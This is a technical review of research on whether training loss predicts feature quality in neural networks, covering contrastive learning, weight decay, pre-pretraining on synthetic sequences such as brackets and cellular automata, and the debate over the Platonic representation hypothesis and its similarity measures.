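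There is good evidence that flatness helps a model keep its abilities when someone changes its weights, but that is different from having features that a linear probe can use. The claim that flatness improves the features themselves still rests mainly on the bracket language and on correlations in small artificial datasets. Training networks on those datasets with a sharpness-aware method, then comparing linear probes at equal loss, would test the claim more directly.

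### Equal contrastive losses

The same problem arises with contrastive losses such as InfoNCE, which train an encoder to match pairs, here two altered versions of the same input. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*. Each input is a list of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the downstream label depends on the first ten. To alter an input, they multiply the last 40 numbers by a random factor between 0 and 1. This should teach an encoder to ignore those numbers, since they change between versions.

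But shrinking a number doesn't change its sign, so an encoder can still identify its input exactly. It can then give every input its own vector and arrange these vectors in an order unrelated to the label.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best case, built by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
| Worst case, built by hand | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network, Adam | 5.039 | 74.1% |
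| Two-layer network, Adam with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The two hand-built encoders have the same loss, but one has perfect downstream accuracy and the other does no better than chance. The linear encoder has the highest loss in the table and nearly perfect accuracy, because it can't compute the signs that would let it identify each input. In the two-layer network, weight decay raised accuracy by 15 points and barely changed the loss. The team chose the strength of the weight decay by its downstream accuracy, so the gain is somewhat larger than someone who didn't know the task in advance would get.

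A general proof uses the same idea. If no two inputs can produce the same altered version, we can shuffle the vectors among the inputs without raising the loss. When the representation has few dimensions compared with the number of inputs, some shuffle leaves a linear classifier with an error close to 50%, so no guarantee based only on the contrastive loss can be informative.

Real photographs come close to meeting this condition. Saunshi and colleagues altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of the same class and trained a classifier to identify which original each altered version came from. It was right more than 99.5% of the time. They also replaced 16 pixels in each altered picture with a code that identified the original. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer used the code to reach a very low loss, but classifying objects from their features was little better than chance. ResNet, a convolutional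 network, did not use the code and had a higher loss, but its features were useful.

The architecture can therefore rule out bad solutions that the loss allows. HaoChen and Ma (2022) developed a theory of this effect in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*. In their theory, an encoder with limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others.

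### Language models trained on real text

Researchers can't train a model on real text to the lowest possible loss, but they can look for settings that improve the loss while harming later performance on other tasks, or the reverse. Weight decay is one such setting. Developers usually set its strength, λ, to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with different values of λ and fine-tuned them on six reasoning tasks.

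| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pre-training loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the models that adapted best were trained with more weight decay than the models that predicted best. Han and colleagues also report that weight decay made the representations easier to separate linearly and reduced overfitting. These findings are more direct evidence about features than the results on forgetting, although the main test was fine-tuning. They tried only a few weight decay values for each model, so the optimal values are approximate.

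Training a model for longer can also lower its loss while making it harder to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion version did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following benchmark and about 2% worse on other benchmarks. The effect didn't appear in OLMo-7B when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

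The saved versions also had different learning rates, since the rate was falling throughout the run. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch and lowered the learning rate to zero in each. They then added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each model. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise hurt it, and beyond some point the added harm outweighed the benefit of further training.

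The two-layer linear network, which learns strong modes before weak ones, shows how this can happen. Suppose the network has d inputs and d outputs, and someone adds noise with variance γ² to every weight after training. Learning a further mode of strength s then changes the expected loss by

(2dγ² − s)s.

The s² part is the gain from fitting the mode, and the rest is the extra damage that noise can do because the network's weights are larger. If d is 100 and γ is 0.1, then 2dγ² is 2. Fitting a mode of strength 4 then lowers the noisy network's loss by 8, but fitting a mode of strength 1 raises it by 1. The network learns weak modes last, so long training eventually adds modes that increase its loss when its weights are disturbed.

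Liu and colleagues found that longer training helped, which seems to conflict with this. Springer and colleagues point out that the earlier models had converged, which models trained on web text rarely do. Liu and colleagues also relied largely on linear probes, which leave a model's features unchanged, whereas fine-tuning can destroy them. OLMo-1B's falling scores after fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence that its features got worse.

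Loss remains a good guide to downstream performance when models differ greatly in size or data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the two usually correlate strongly, and OLMo-1B, when tested without fine-tuning, improved on every benchmark throughout pre-training. Loss is a much poorer guide for choosing among similar models. Yano and colleagues trained seven models at each size, with losses that differed by at most 0.13. Before any fine-tuning, the model with the lowest loss scored 1.2 points below the best on standard benchmarks at 1 billion parameters, and 1.8 points below at 8 billion. Differences of this size matter to someone choosing a training recipe, but they are small compared with the total gain from pre-training.

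### Two networks that draw the same skull

Benchmarks may miss differences in how networks organise what they have learned. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks with nearly identical outputs. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture, in this case a skull. Plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel also produces a picture, which shows what that neuron contributes.

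The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations, and nobody was aiming for a skull. The second network had the same architecture, but Kumar and colleagues started it from random weights and trained it with SGD to reproduce the skull.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the SGD network, the neurons produce irregular patches, and the two sides match only at the output. Changing any one weight distorts the picture without a recognisable pattern. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, in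 several unconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should vary separately affect one another.

The difference between the networks remained when Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions of variation instead of single neurons, and moved the weights in random directions. These tests address the objection that the SGD network might contain the same tidy features in different coordinates, as an encoder multiplied by an invertible matrix would.

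They attribute the difference to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder were symmetric long before they looked like faces, so later changes built on that symmetry, while SGD trained its network directly on the finished image. Evolution alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because in an earlier study, networks evolved to match a Picbreeder image as a fixed target ended up with many more neurons and connections than the originals.

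This shows that networks with the same output can differ internally, but it provides little evidence about transfer, because Kumar and colleagues tested how the pictures changed with the weights, not whether either network learned a second picture faster. The comparison also favours Picbreeder. The target was a picture that one of its networks already produced compactly, and people had selected it and its ancestors from a great many others. Most importantly, a network that learns one picture gains little from storing a regularity only once. The gain is larger when a network has to predict many things, such as hundreds of animal classes that all depend on fur.

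Kumar and colleagues suggest that large language models may have the same defect. They cite GPT-3, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for counting different things. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence, and it could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. These examples come from a few attempts with models that are now old. They show that an ability didn't carry over from one setting to another, but that could also happen if a single mechanism received unfamiliar input. Studies of the mechanisms themselves are more relevant, such as those that found that Othello networks rely on collections of local rules.

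Kumar and colleagues suggest that entanglement may explain why individual neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated concepts. But *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In November 2026, Anthropic researchers also reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If these findings hold for other models, they weaken the case for widespread entanglement. They don't rule out fracture, because two neurons with one main function each could still detect the same concept in different contexts.

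SGD can also find shared structure when the data contain enough of it, as it did in the seven-source task of Dragutinović and colleagues. The skull example shows that SGD doesn't always find this structure, but it doesn't show that large models fail to. Kumar and colleagues say that more data might lead to unified features, and propose training one network to draw many skulls to see whether it begins to represent their symmetry.

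## How much of transfer comes from the content of the training data?

Pre-training can help with a new task even when the pre-training labels are random or the sequences have no meaning, so knowledge of content can't fully explain transfer. Pre-training can also give a network a computation that works with any content, such as finding an earlier copy of the current token, or weights that make further training faster. Researchers can separate these effects by removing the meaning from either the pre-training task or the new one and measuring how much transfer remains.

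### Random labels

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a deep image classifier on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels (*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*). They then trained the same network on 25,000 other pictures with real labels, and it fitted these faster than a network that started from random weights. Cross-entropy training tends to enlarge the weights, which can itself speed up later training, so the team shrank the pre-trained weights back to their original overall size and found that the network still fitted the new pictures faster.

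The labels contained no information, so the help must have come from the pictures. For the first layer, a symmetry argument shows how. Suppose the inputs have two independent Gaussian coordinates, x₁ and x₂, centred on zero, with variances of 4 and 1. Flipping the sign of x₁ in every example leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. It also makes no difference to the random labels or to the distribution of starting weights. Training is therefore as likely to end at the weights (−w₁, w₂) as at (w₁, w₂), and

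E[w₁w₂] = E[−w₁w₂] = 0.

In general, the covariance matrix of the first layer's trained weights has the same eigenvectors as the covariance matrix of the inputs. These eigenvectors are the data's principal components.

Untrained weights also satisfy this condition, because they vary equally in every direction. Training makes their spread unequal. In experiments, the weights' spread along a direction first rose and then fell as the data's variance in that direction increased. To test whether this spread explains the head start, Maennel and colleagues replaced the trained first-layer filters with random draws from a Gaussian with the same covariance. In a small network, the new filters recovered almost the entire gain in speed.

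The team could even skip the random labels by building starting weights for three convolutional layers directly from the principal components of each layer's input. After 100 steps of training on real labels, test accuracy was 40%, compared with 31% from ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, it was 56%, compared with 53%. Based on these results, nearly all the gain came from better starting weights and none from knowledge of classes.

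Later layers can cancel the benefit of pre-training on random labels. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, pre-training slowed training on the next task. Many ReLU neurons in the later layers stopped responding to most pictures as soon as the new task began, leaving the network with less usable capacity. Wider layers reduced the problem. Even when pre-training on random labels sped up later training, the final test accuracy on real labels was lower than without pre-training.

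### Shuffled images

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) kept the pre-training task unchanged but scrambled the downstream images to remove their meaning. They first fine-tuned a 50-layer ImageNet classifier on 50,000 intact images from each of several collections, including photographs, clip art and quick sketches. The classifier reached 74.3% accuracy on clip art, compared with 57.9% for the same architecture trained from random weights. They then cut the downstream images into square blocks, shuffled the blocks and repeated the comparison. Smaller blocks destroy more shapes and textures, and one-pixel blocks preserve only the set of pixel values.

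On photographs and clip art, the relative advantage in final accuracy shrank as the blocks got smaller. This is good evidence that much of the advantage came from reusing visual features. On sketches, which look little like ImageNet photographs, the advantage did not shrink in this way.

Training speed followed a different pattern. Networks starting from random weights learned far more slowly as the blocks shrank, while the pre-trained ones kept roughly the same speed. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the steady speed to low-level pixel statistics, which shuffling preserves. The size of the pre-trained weights could have a similar effect, and we can't separate the two effects by shuffling.

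Training speed and final accuracy also depended differently on how long the network had trained on ImageNet. The gain in speed began to level off with the version saved after about ten passes through ImageNet, but final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving with versions saved up to about the sixtieth pass.

### From music and brackets to Spanish

Language allows a more thorough test, because researchers can generate sequences with no subject matter. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on various sequences. They then froze the recurrent layers and retrained only the word embeddings on Spanish. The embeddings could learn about individual Spanish words, but the frozen layers had to connect those words using what they had already learned. They also scrambled the word numbering so that no two languages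 shared vocabulary.

The table gives perplexity on Spanish text, where perplexity is e raised to the average loss in nats. A perplexity of 100 means the next word is as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely words. The last column converts perplexity back into loss and shows how much of the loss gap between random words and Spanish each source closed.

| Training data for the frozen layers | Perplexity on Spanish | Share of the gap closed |
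|---|---|---|
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 493 | 0% |
| Piano music | 256 | 29% |
| Nested brackets | 171 | 47% |
| Paired tokens that need not nest | 170 | 47% |
| Java code | 139 | 56% |
| English | 85 | 78% |
| Spanish | 52 | 100% |

The paired tokens are the most informative case. They differ from the random words only because each token appears twice, at a distance typical of linked words in Spanish. To predict them well, a network has to remember which tokens still lack a partner. Learning to do this closed almost half the gap, and nesting the pairs properly didn't close it any further. The rest of the gap probably depends on properties of human language, since languages with grammar more like Spanish tended to transfer better. The comparison is imperfect because the music and code collections were much smaller than the others.

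Papadimitriou and Jurafsky extended the method to transformers in *Injecting structural hints* (2023), which trains a model on a single formal structure and then fine-tunes it on English, Japanese or Basque. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues compared structures to find which work best. They trained Pythia models briefly on generated sequences before training them on web text, a procedure called pre-pretraining. The best sequences contained many types of brackets that all had to close but could cross, as in "([)]". With these, a 1-billion-parameter model needed 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer than the 1.63 billion it otherwise needed to reach the same loss. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

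Several controls rule out simpler explanations for why the brackets help. Pre-pretraining on random strings led to a worse later loss than no pre-pretraining. Sequences that matched the brackets' statistics for one, two or three tokens in a row, but didn't follow their rule, did worse than the brackets. Strings that repeat themselves, such as "123123", didn't help either, so exact copying doesn't seem to be enough for a transformer. Training on too many brackets also did harm.

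Hu and colleagues then checked whether the model reuses what it learned from brackets. A transformer block contains several attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. The team found the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets, trained the model on text, and disabled the other half. The model predicted text better than it did with a random half disabled, though not as well as with all its heads. This supports the explanation that the model reuses computations it learned from brackets when it predicts text.

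### Learning from arbitrary rules

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used data generated by simple list operations, such as sorting and removing duplicates. With 2.1 million tokens of this data, a model needed only 55% of the usual amount of web text to reach its usual loss. It needed 67% of the usual amount for code and, with 10.4 million generated tokens, 86% for mathematics.

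In one task, a small transformer saw 30 pairs of symbols and had to give the partner of one symbol. Training it on brackets beforehand raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. Across such tasks, the benefit disappeared when the team shuffled the generated sequences. Accuracy also fell sharply when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement. At least for these artificial tasks, the gain therefore came from the computation the weights had learned rather than from their sizes.

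In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated grids of coloured cells that change over time. A small network with random weights set the rule for each sequence, so the model had to infer a new rule each time. Such data can be rich in epiplexity, or learnable structure. Models of up to 3 billion parameters that were first trained on 164 million tokens of this data reached the baseline's final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, and their own final perplexity was 4% to 6% lower.

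The team compared several starting points for a 400-million-parameter model:

| Starting weights | Final perplexity on web text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 17.83 |
| Random weights imitating the attention patterns of trained transformers | 17.81 |
| Random weights with the simple statistics of automaton-trained weights | 17.77 |
| Automaton-trained weights | 16.32 |

Simple weight statistics account for only about 4% of the 1.51-point improvement. Compared with untrained models, the automaton-trained models also had 22 times as many attention heads that could help continue a repeated pattern. After "A B … A", such a head attends to B. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from computations like this.

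The studies disagree about which parts of the model store the benefit. When Lee and colleagues reset parts of the pre-trained model, resetting attention hurt performance most, and keeping the feedforward networks made results on web text worse. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) also attributes transfer from music to attention, noting that a theme can return after a long development much as a verb agrees with a distant subject. But Jiang and colleagues found that attention mattered most for pure code and the feedforward networks for natural language. Transferring only the feedforward networks cut the web text needed from 55% to 42%. The studies used different generated data and model sizes, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

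### A better starting point for the baseline

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues cast doubt on much of this in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). They repeated the automaton experiment with a 400-million-parameter model and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. Then they changed only the initial standard deviation of the token embeddings, from 1 to 0.02. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the automaton-trained model no longer had an advantage.

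This is consistent with the table above, because Lee and colleagues tested whether statistics copied from trained weights could replace the automata, but not whether the baseline's embeddings started at a good size. Stern and colleagues didn't retune the amount of automaton data for the new setting, so the comparison may somewhat favour the baseline. They did tune it in a second experiment, with a 336-million-parameter model. Training on brackets and automata first still helped when the model then saw only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not when it saw a billion. A plausible explanation is that models learn useful computations from the generated data, but a well-initialised model soon learns the same computations from text.

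Training on the generated data also uses computation. When Stern and colleagues fixed the total computing budget, using part of it for generated data never lowered the loss on text. Repeating the same 100 million tokens of text worked better. The result held for an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens. They also describe another 2026 study that reproduced the gain from brackets under the original conditions but not consistently across model sizes, tokenisers and languages.

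They argue that the models forget what they learned. Loss on brackets, automata and computer code began to rise as soon as training switched to ordinary text. Mixing the same data in throughout training prevented the rise but didn't significantly improve predictions of text. The experiment with disabled heads suggests that a model can stop predicting brackets well and still use the heads that once matched them, so rising loss on brackets doesn't prove that the computation is gone. The rise for code is stronger evidence of forgetting, because code shares many tokens with text.

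### Why faster training isn't the same as better features

A gain in training speed depends on the baseline, so choosing better starting weights or a better learning rate for the baseline can remove it. In the two-layer linear network, for example, larger starting weights speed up learning even though they contain no information about the task, and the network still learns the same function.

Freezing the features removes this ambiguity because the network can't learn the ones it lacks. Of the experiments on generated sequences, the one with LSTMs comes closest to such a test. The team froze the recurrent layers, so faster training can't explain their advantage over layers trained on random words. But the team retrained the embeddings, so the result shows that the layers' computations can be reused, not that a linear probe could extract information about Spanish from them. The main transformer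 experiments let every weight change, and most of them measured loss or the amount of training needed. To test the features directly, researchers could freeze a bracket-trained transformer, retrain only its embeddings on text, and probe it for properties such as grammatical number, with an untrained transformer as the control.

To learn features that represent particular content, a network still needs data with information about that content. For example, training on sequences of brackets may teach a transformer to connect a verb to its distant subject, but not the order of the months. Word embeddings can represent that order because their training text contains seasonal words, which bracket sequences lack.

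## Do different networks converge on the same features?

Capable networks increasingly represent the same examples as similar, but the distances between examples match much less across networks. If the data and the objective determine a network's features, rather than accidents of training, then networks with different architectures and random starting weights should learn similar features. Similar features could also result from similar training procedures, which give networks the same implicit bias.

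### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, objectives and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. The pictures and text used to train networks correspond to those shadows.

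Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so each added task narrows the choice. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to compute the best representation, if there is one. Third, deep networks are biased toward simple solutions, which makes a large network less likely to use its spare capacity on an odd one. The first cause comes from the data and objective and the third from the network and its training, so the hypothesis combines two of the explanations that convergence might help to separate.

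"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested 78 image models with linear probes on 19 classification tasks. The models that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another. The paper then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more its representations of the captions agreed with a vision model's representations of the pictures. But the agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

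There is a simple argument for why text and pictures might lead to the same features. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, two pictures would occur together exactly as often as their matching descriptions. Some contrastive learners, much like word2vec, make the inner product of two items' vectors equal to the items' pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Such a learner would then get the same inner products from either kind of data. Real pictures and captions don't match one to one, though. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a picture.

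### Two measures of agreement

The dispute over this hypothesis depends on how researchers measure agreement. Neighbour overlap takes the k inputs whose vectors are closest to input i in network A, N_A(i), and does the same for network B:

overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Most of these studies use k = 10. For captioned pictures, the measure compares a picture's neighbours in the vision model with its caption's neighbours in the language model.

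Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the inner products at once. Let K_ij be the inner product of network A's vectors for inputs i and j, after subtracting the average vector, and let L_ij be the same for network B. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²), summing over all pairs i and j.

It equals 1 when a rotation, a shift and a uniform rescaling turn one set of vectors into the other.

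The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose each network represents a word by a single number:

| | cat | dog | car | truck | oak | tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap is 1 for k = 1. But CKA is only 0.25, because with one-dimensional features it is the squared correlation between the two rows. CKA can also be high when the overlap is 0. If one network places four animals at 0, 1, 3 and 4 and four vehicles at 100, 101, 103 and 104, and a second network swaps the middle two in each group, every nearest neighbour changes but CKA stays above 0.999.

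Stretching the features along one direction can change both measures, just as it can change class separation, even though an unpenalised linear probe can still read just as much from them. Allowing any linear map between the networks' features would fix this but make agreement too easy to find. With 1,024 examples and 4,096 dimensions, for instance, some linear map can usually match the two sets of vectors exactly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore argues that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis without specifying which differences between representations count.

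### Correcting for chance

Large networks can seem to agree more just because they are large. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons. The expected CKA between unrelated representations grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Width doesn't inflate neighbour overlap, because the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n examples, or about 1% in the Wikipedia test.

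To correct both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and recomputed the best score each time. They took a high percentile of these scores as the threshold τ and defined

calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

with negative values set to zero.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods but not on global geometry, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis. Huh and colleagues had also found only a weak trend with CKA, which was one reason they chose neighbour overlap.

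### The replies

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) replied that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on it. The paper therefore used a global measure that records only which points are linked. Each network's examples are joined in a minimum spanning tree, which connects them all with the smallest total length of links, and the measure is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. After calibration, this share also grew with capability. When the paper also required the lengths of the shared links to match closely, most of the agreement disappeared and the growth flattened. It concluded that networks converge on which examples are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

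A month later, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that the tree measure is mostly local. The tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the shared links in the paper's vision–language pairs.

Shi and colleagues also argue that the calibration itself can remove the growth in CKA. For two layers with randomly paired inputs, the expected CKA is

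√(D_A · D_B) / (n − 1),

where D is a layer's effective dimension, which is large when the variance is spread over many directions. Shuffling finds the best chance score anywhere in the two networks, so τ depends on the layers with the largest effective dimension, even if the real match is elsewhere.

Suppose a small model's best CKA with a vision model is 0.40 and the highest chance level among its layers is 0.10. Its calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.33. A larger model has a best CKA of 0.45, but one of its other layers has a chance level of 0.30, so its calibrated score is (0.45 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 0.21. The larger model gets a lower calibrated score even though its best-matching layer is more similar to the vision model.

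Measurements on four families of language models fit this account. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models, using the best pair of layers.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia kept its trend and was also the family in which CKA grew faster than the chance level. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any family.

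This is a good reason to think global convergence is still possible, but it doesn't show that it happens. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each. The LLaMA-1 trend still reversed when Shi and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, which they hadn't expected. The trends also depend on how the vectors are prepared. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, both CKA and neighbour overlap grew with model size under Huh and colleagues' method, which clips extreme values, but fell without the clipping.

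### How fine the agreement is

Two networks can easily agree on an item's nearest neighbours when the collection is small. If it contains only a few cars, those will be a car's nearest neighbours in both a vision model and a language model. In a large collection, the nearest may be cars in the same pose for the vision model and cars of the same make for the language model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection from 1,024 image-text pairs to 15 million. The overlap between the two models' 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so the models agree on broad categories but not on details within them.

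The loss of agreement is much smaller for more similar networks. Shi and colleagues measured overlap on collections of 256 to 16,384 pictures or captions, again with k fixed at 10. They estimate that making the collection ten times larger reduces the overlap by about 73% for a vision model paired with a language model, 38% for two vision models, and 2% for two Pythia models that differ only in their random seed. So the two Pythia models agree nearly as much at a fine scale as at a coarse one.

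Koepke and colleagues also found that, among newer language models, the more capable ones no longer agreed more with vision models. The captions may partly explain this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models using several sets of captions. The correlation between neighbour overlap and scores on a general-knowledge exam was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions. It was still 0.59 after the team shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so content seems to matter more than length. Neighbour overlap did not correlate significantly with scores on mathematics problems.

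On the Wikipedia pairs, Herbst and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.14 between a vision model and a language model, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind. With better captions, the vision-language overlap exceeded 0.3. The highest agreement never involved a final layer, which fits the evidence that last layers specialise in the training task.

Networks might agree on which objects are close together but not on the exact distances because they recognise the same attributes and weight them differently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) models each object as having a few attributes, such as "animal" or "striped". Each network gives every attribute a direction and represents an object as the sum of its attributes' directions, each multiplied by a strength specific to that network. The paper proves that, if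 the directions are nearly perpendicular and there is little noise, objects that share enough attributes are close together in every such network, while the exact distances depend on the strengths. In this model, the attributes come from the data, the strengths and directions depend on the architecture and training, and the noise comes from limited data. Consistent with this, agreement between language models and text-embedding models was higher for more common words.

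### When the training procedure causes the agreement

Networks can also converge on the same features when neither the data nor the loss requires it. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study deep linear networks that learn the same noisy targets from differently transformed inputs. For example, suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance one, and the targets are x₁ and x₂ plus equal amounts of random noise. The hidden vector is (t₁x₁, t₂x₂), and the head divides its entries by t₁ and t₂. All nonzero values of t₁ and t₂ give the same predictions and therefore the same loss.

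SGD can, because it takes steps of finite size on random examples. With learning rate η, it approximately minimises

L + η · E[‖∇ℓ‖²],

where L is the average loss and ∇ℓ is the gradient on a single example. As in the drift towards flat minima, noisy targets keep this gradient from vanishing at the optimum. In the small case, the extra term is proportional to

t₁² + t₂² + 1/t₁² + 1/t₂².

It is 8.5 for (2, ½) and reaches its minimum of 4 at (1, 1), apart from changes of sign. If a second network receives the stretched inputs z₁x₁ and z₂x₂, the last two terms are multiplied by (z₁² + z₂²)/2, which changes the best t₁ and t₂ by the same factor. The second network therefore has the same hidden vector, up to scale.

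The theorem extends this to networks of any depth, as long as they are wide enough to fit the targets, and to any invertible transformation of the inputs. At the minimum of the modified loss, as the learning rate approaches zero, every layer of one network matches every layer of the other up to rotation and scale, so their CKA is 1. Ziyin and Chuang don't prove that SGD reaches this minimum, and they assume that the noise doesn't depend on the input. Transforming the targets can also break the agreement.

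None of Huh and colleagues' three causes applies here. There is only one task, and all the solutions compute the same function, so neither capacity nor a preference for simple functions distinguishes them. Changing the training procedure can also remove the agreement. If weight decay determines the solution and SGD's extra term is absent, t₁ and t₂ become √z₁ and √z₂. A network whose first input was stretched fourfold then learns (2x₁, x₂), while one with unstretched inputs learns (x₁, x₂), and their CKA is about 0.86. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the full data does not favor one solution in this way, so its solution depends on the starting weights.

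Shi and colleagues tested how the training procedure affects agreement between linear autoencoders. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs met their standard for CKA at any finite number of training examples. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. This is consistent with the theorem, because both runs in a pair received inputs in the same form and weight decay led them to the same solution. In their image classifiers with 250,000 pictures, the neighbours in a layer of the head agreed in all 96 pairs of runs, even without weight decay.

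### What agreement can decide

The data in the linear example force the network to keep both x₁ and x₂, but how strongly each appears depends on the procedure. A linear probe can recover either input from any of the solutions if there is no noise and no penalty on the probe's weights. Low CKA between two networks therefore doesn't show that their features differ in usefulness. Even a CKA of 1 doesn't show that the data alone determined the features.

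Vision and language models are trained on different data, so disagreement between them is also weak evidence against the idea that data determine features. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds provide a better test. If their neighbours agree closely, the starting weights can't have determined those neighbours, but the data and the shared training procedure are both still possible causes. The adversarially trained transformers showed that the data and a low loss don't fully determine the features.

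Agreement between networks also doesn't establish what a feature represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies an old philosophical problem to the Platonic hypothesis. Suppose an activation responds to dogs, but also to horses in poor light. It might represent dogs and sometimes respond in error, or it might represent something that covers both. Finding exactly the same activation in a second network wouldn't settle which. Two networks could also share a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, which would fail on a downstream task with cows on a beach.

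A more decisive experiment would be to train many networks on the same data to the same loss, varying the random seed in one group and the optimiser in another. If changing the optimiser reduced the agreement between the networks' features much more than changing the seed did, part of what networks normally share would come from the training procedure. Linear probes on new tasks could then show whether that part matters for transfer.
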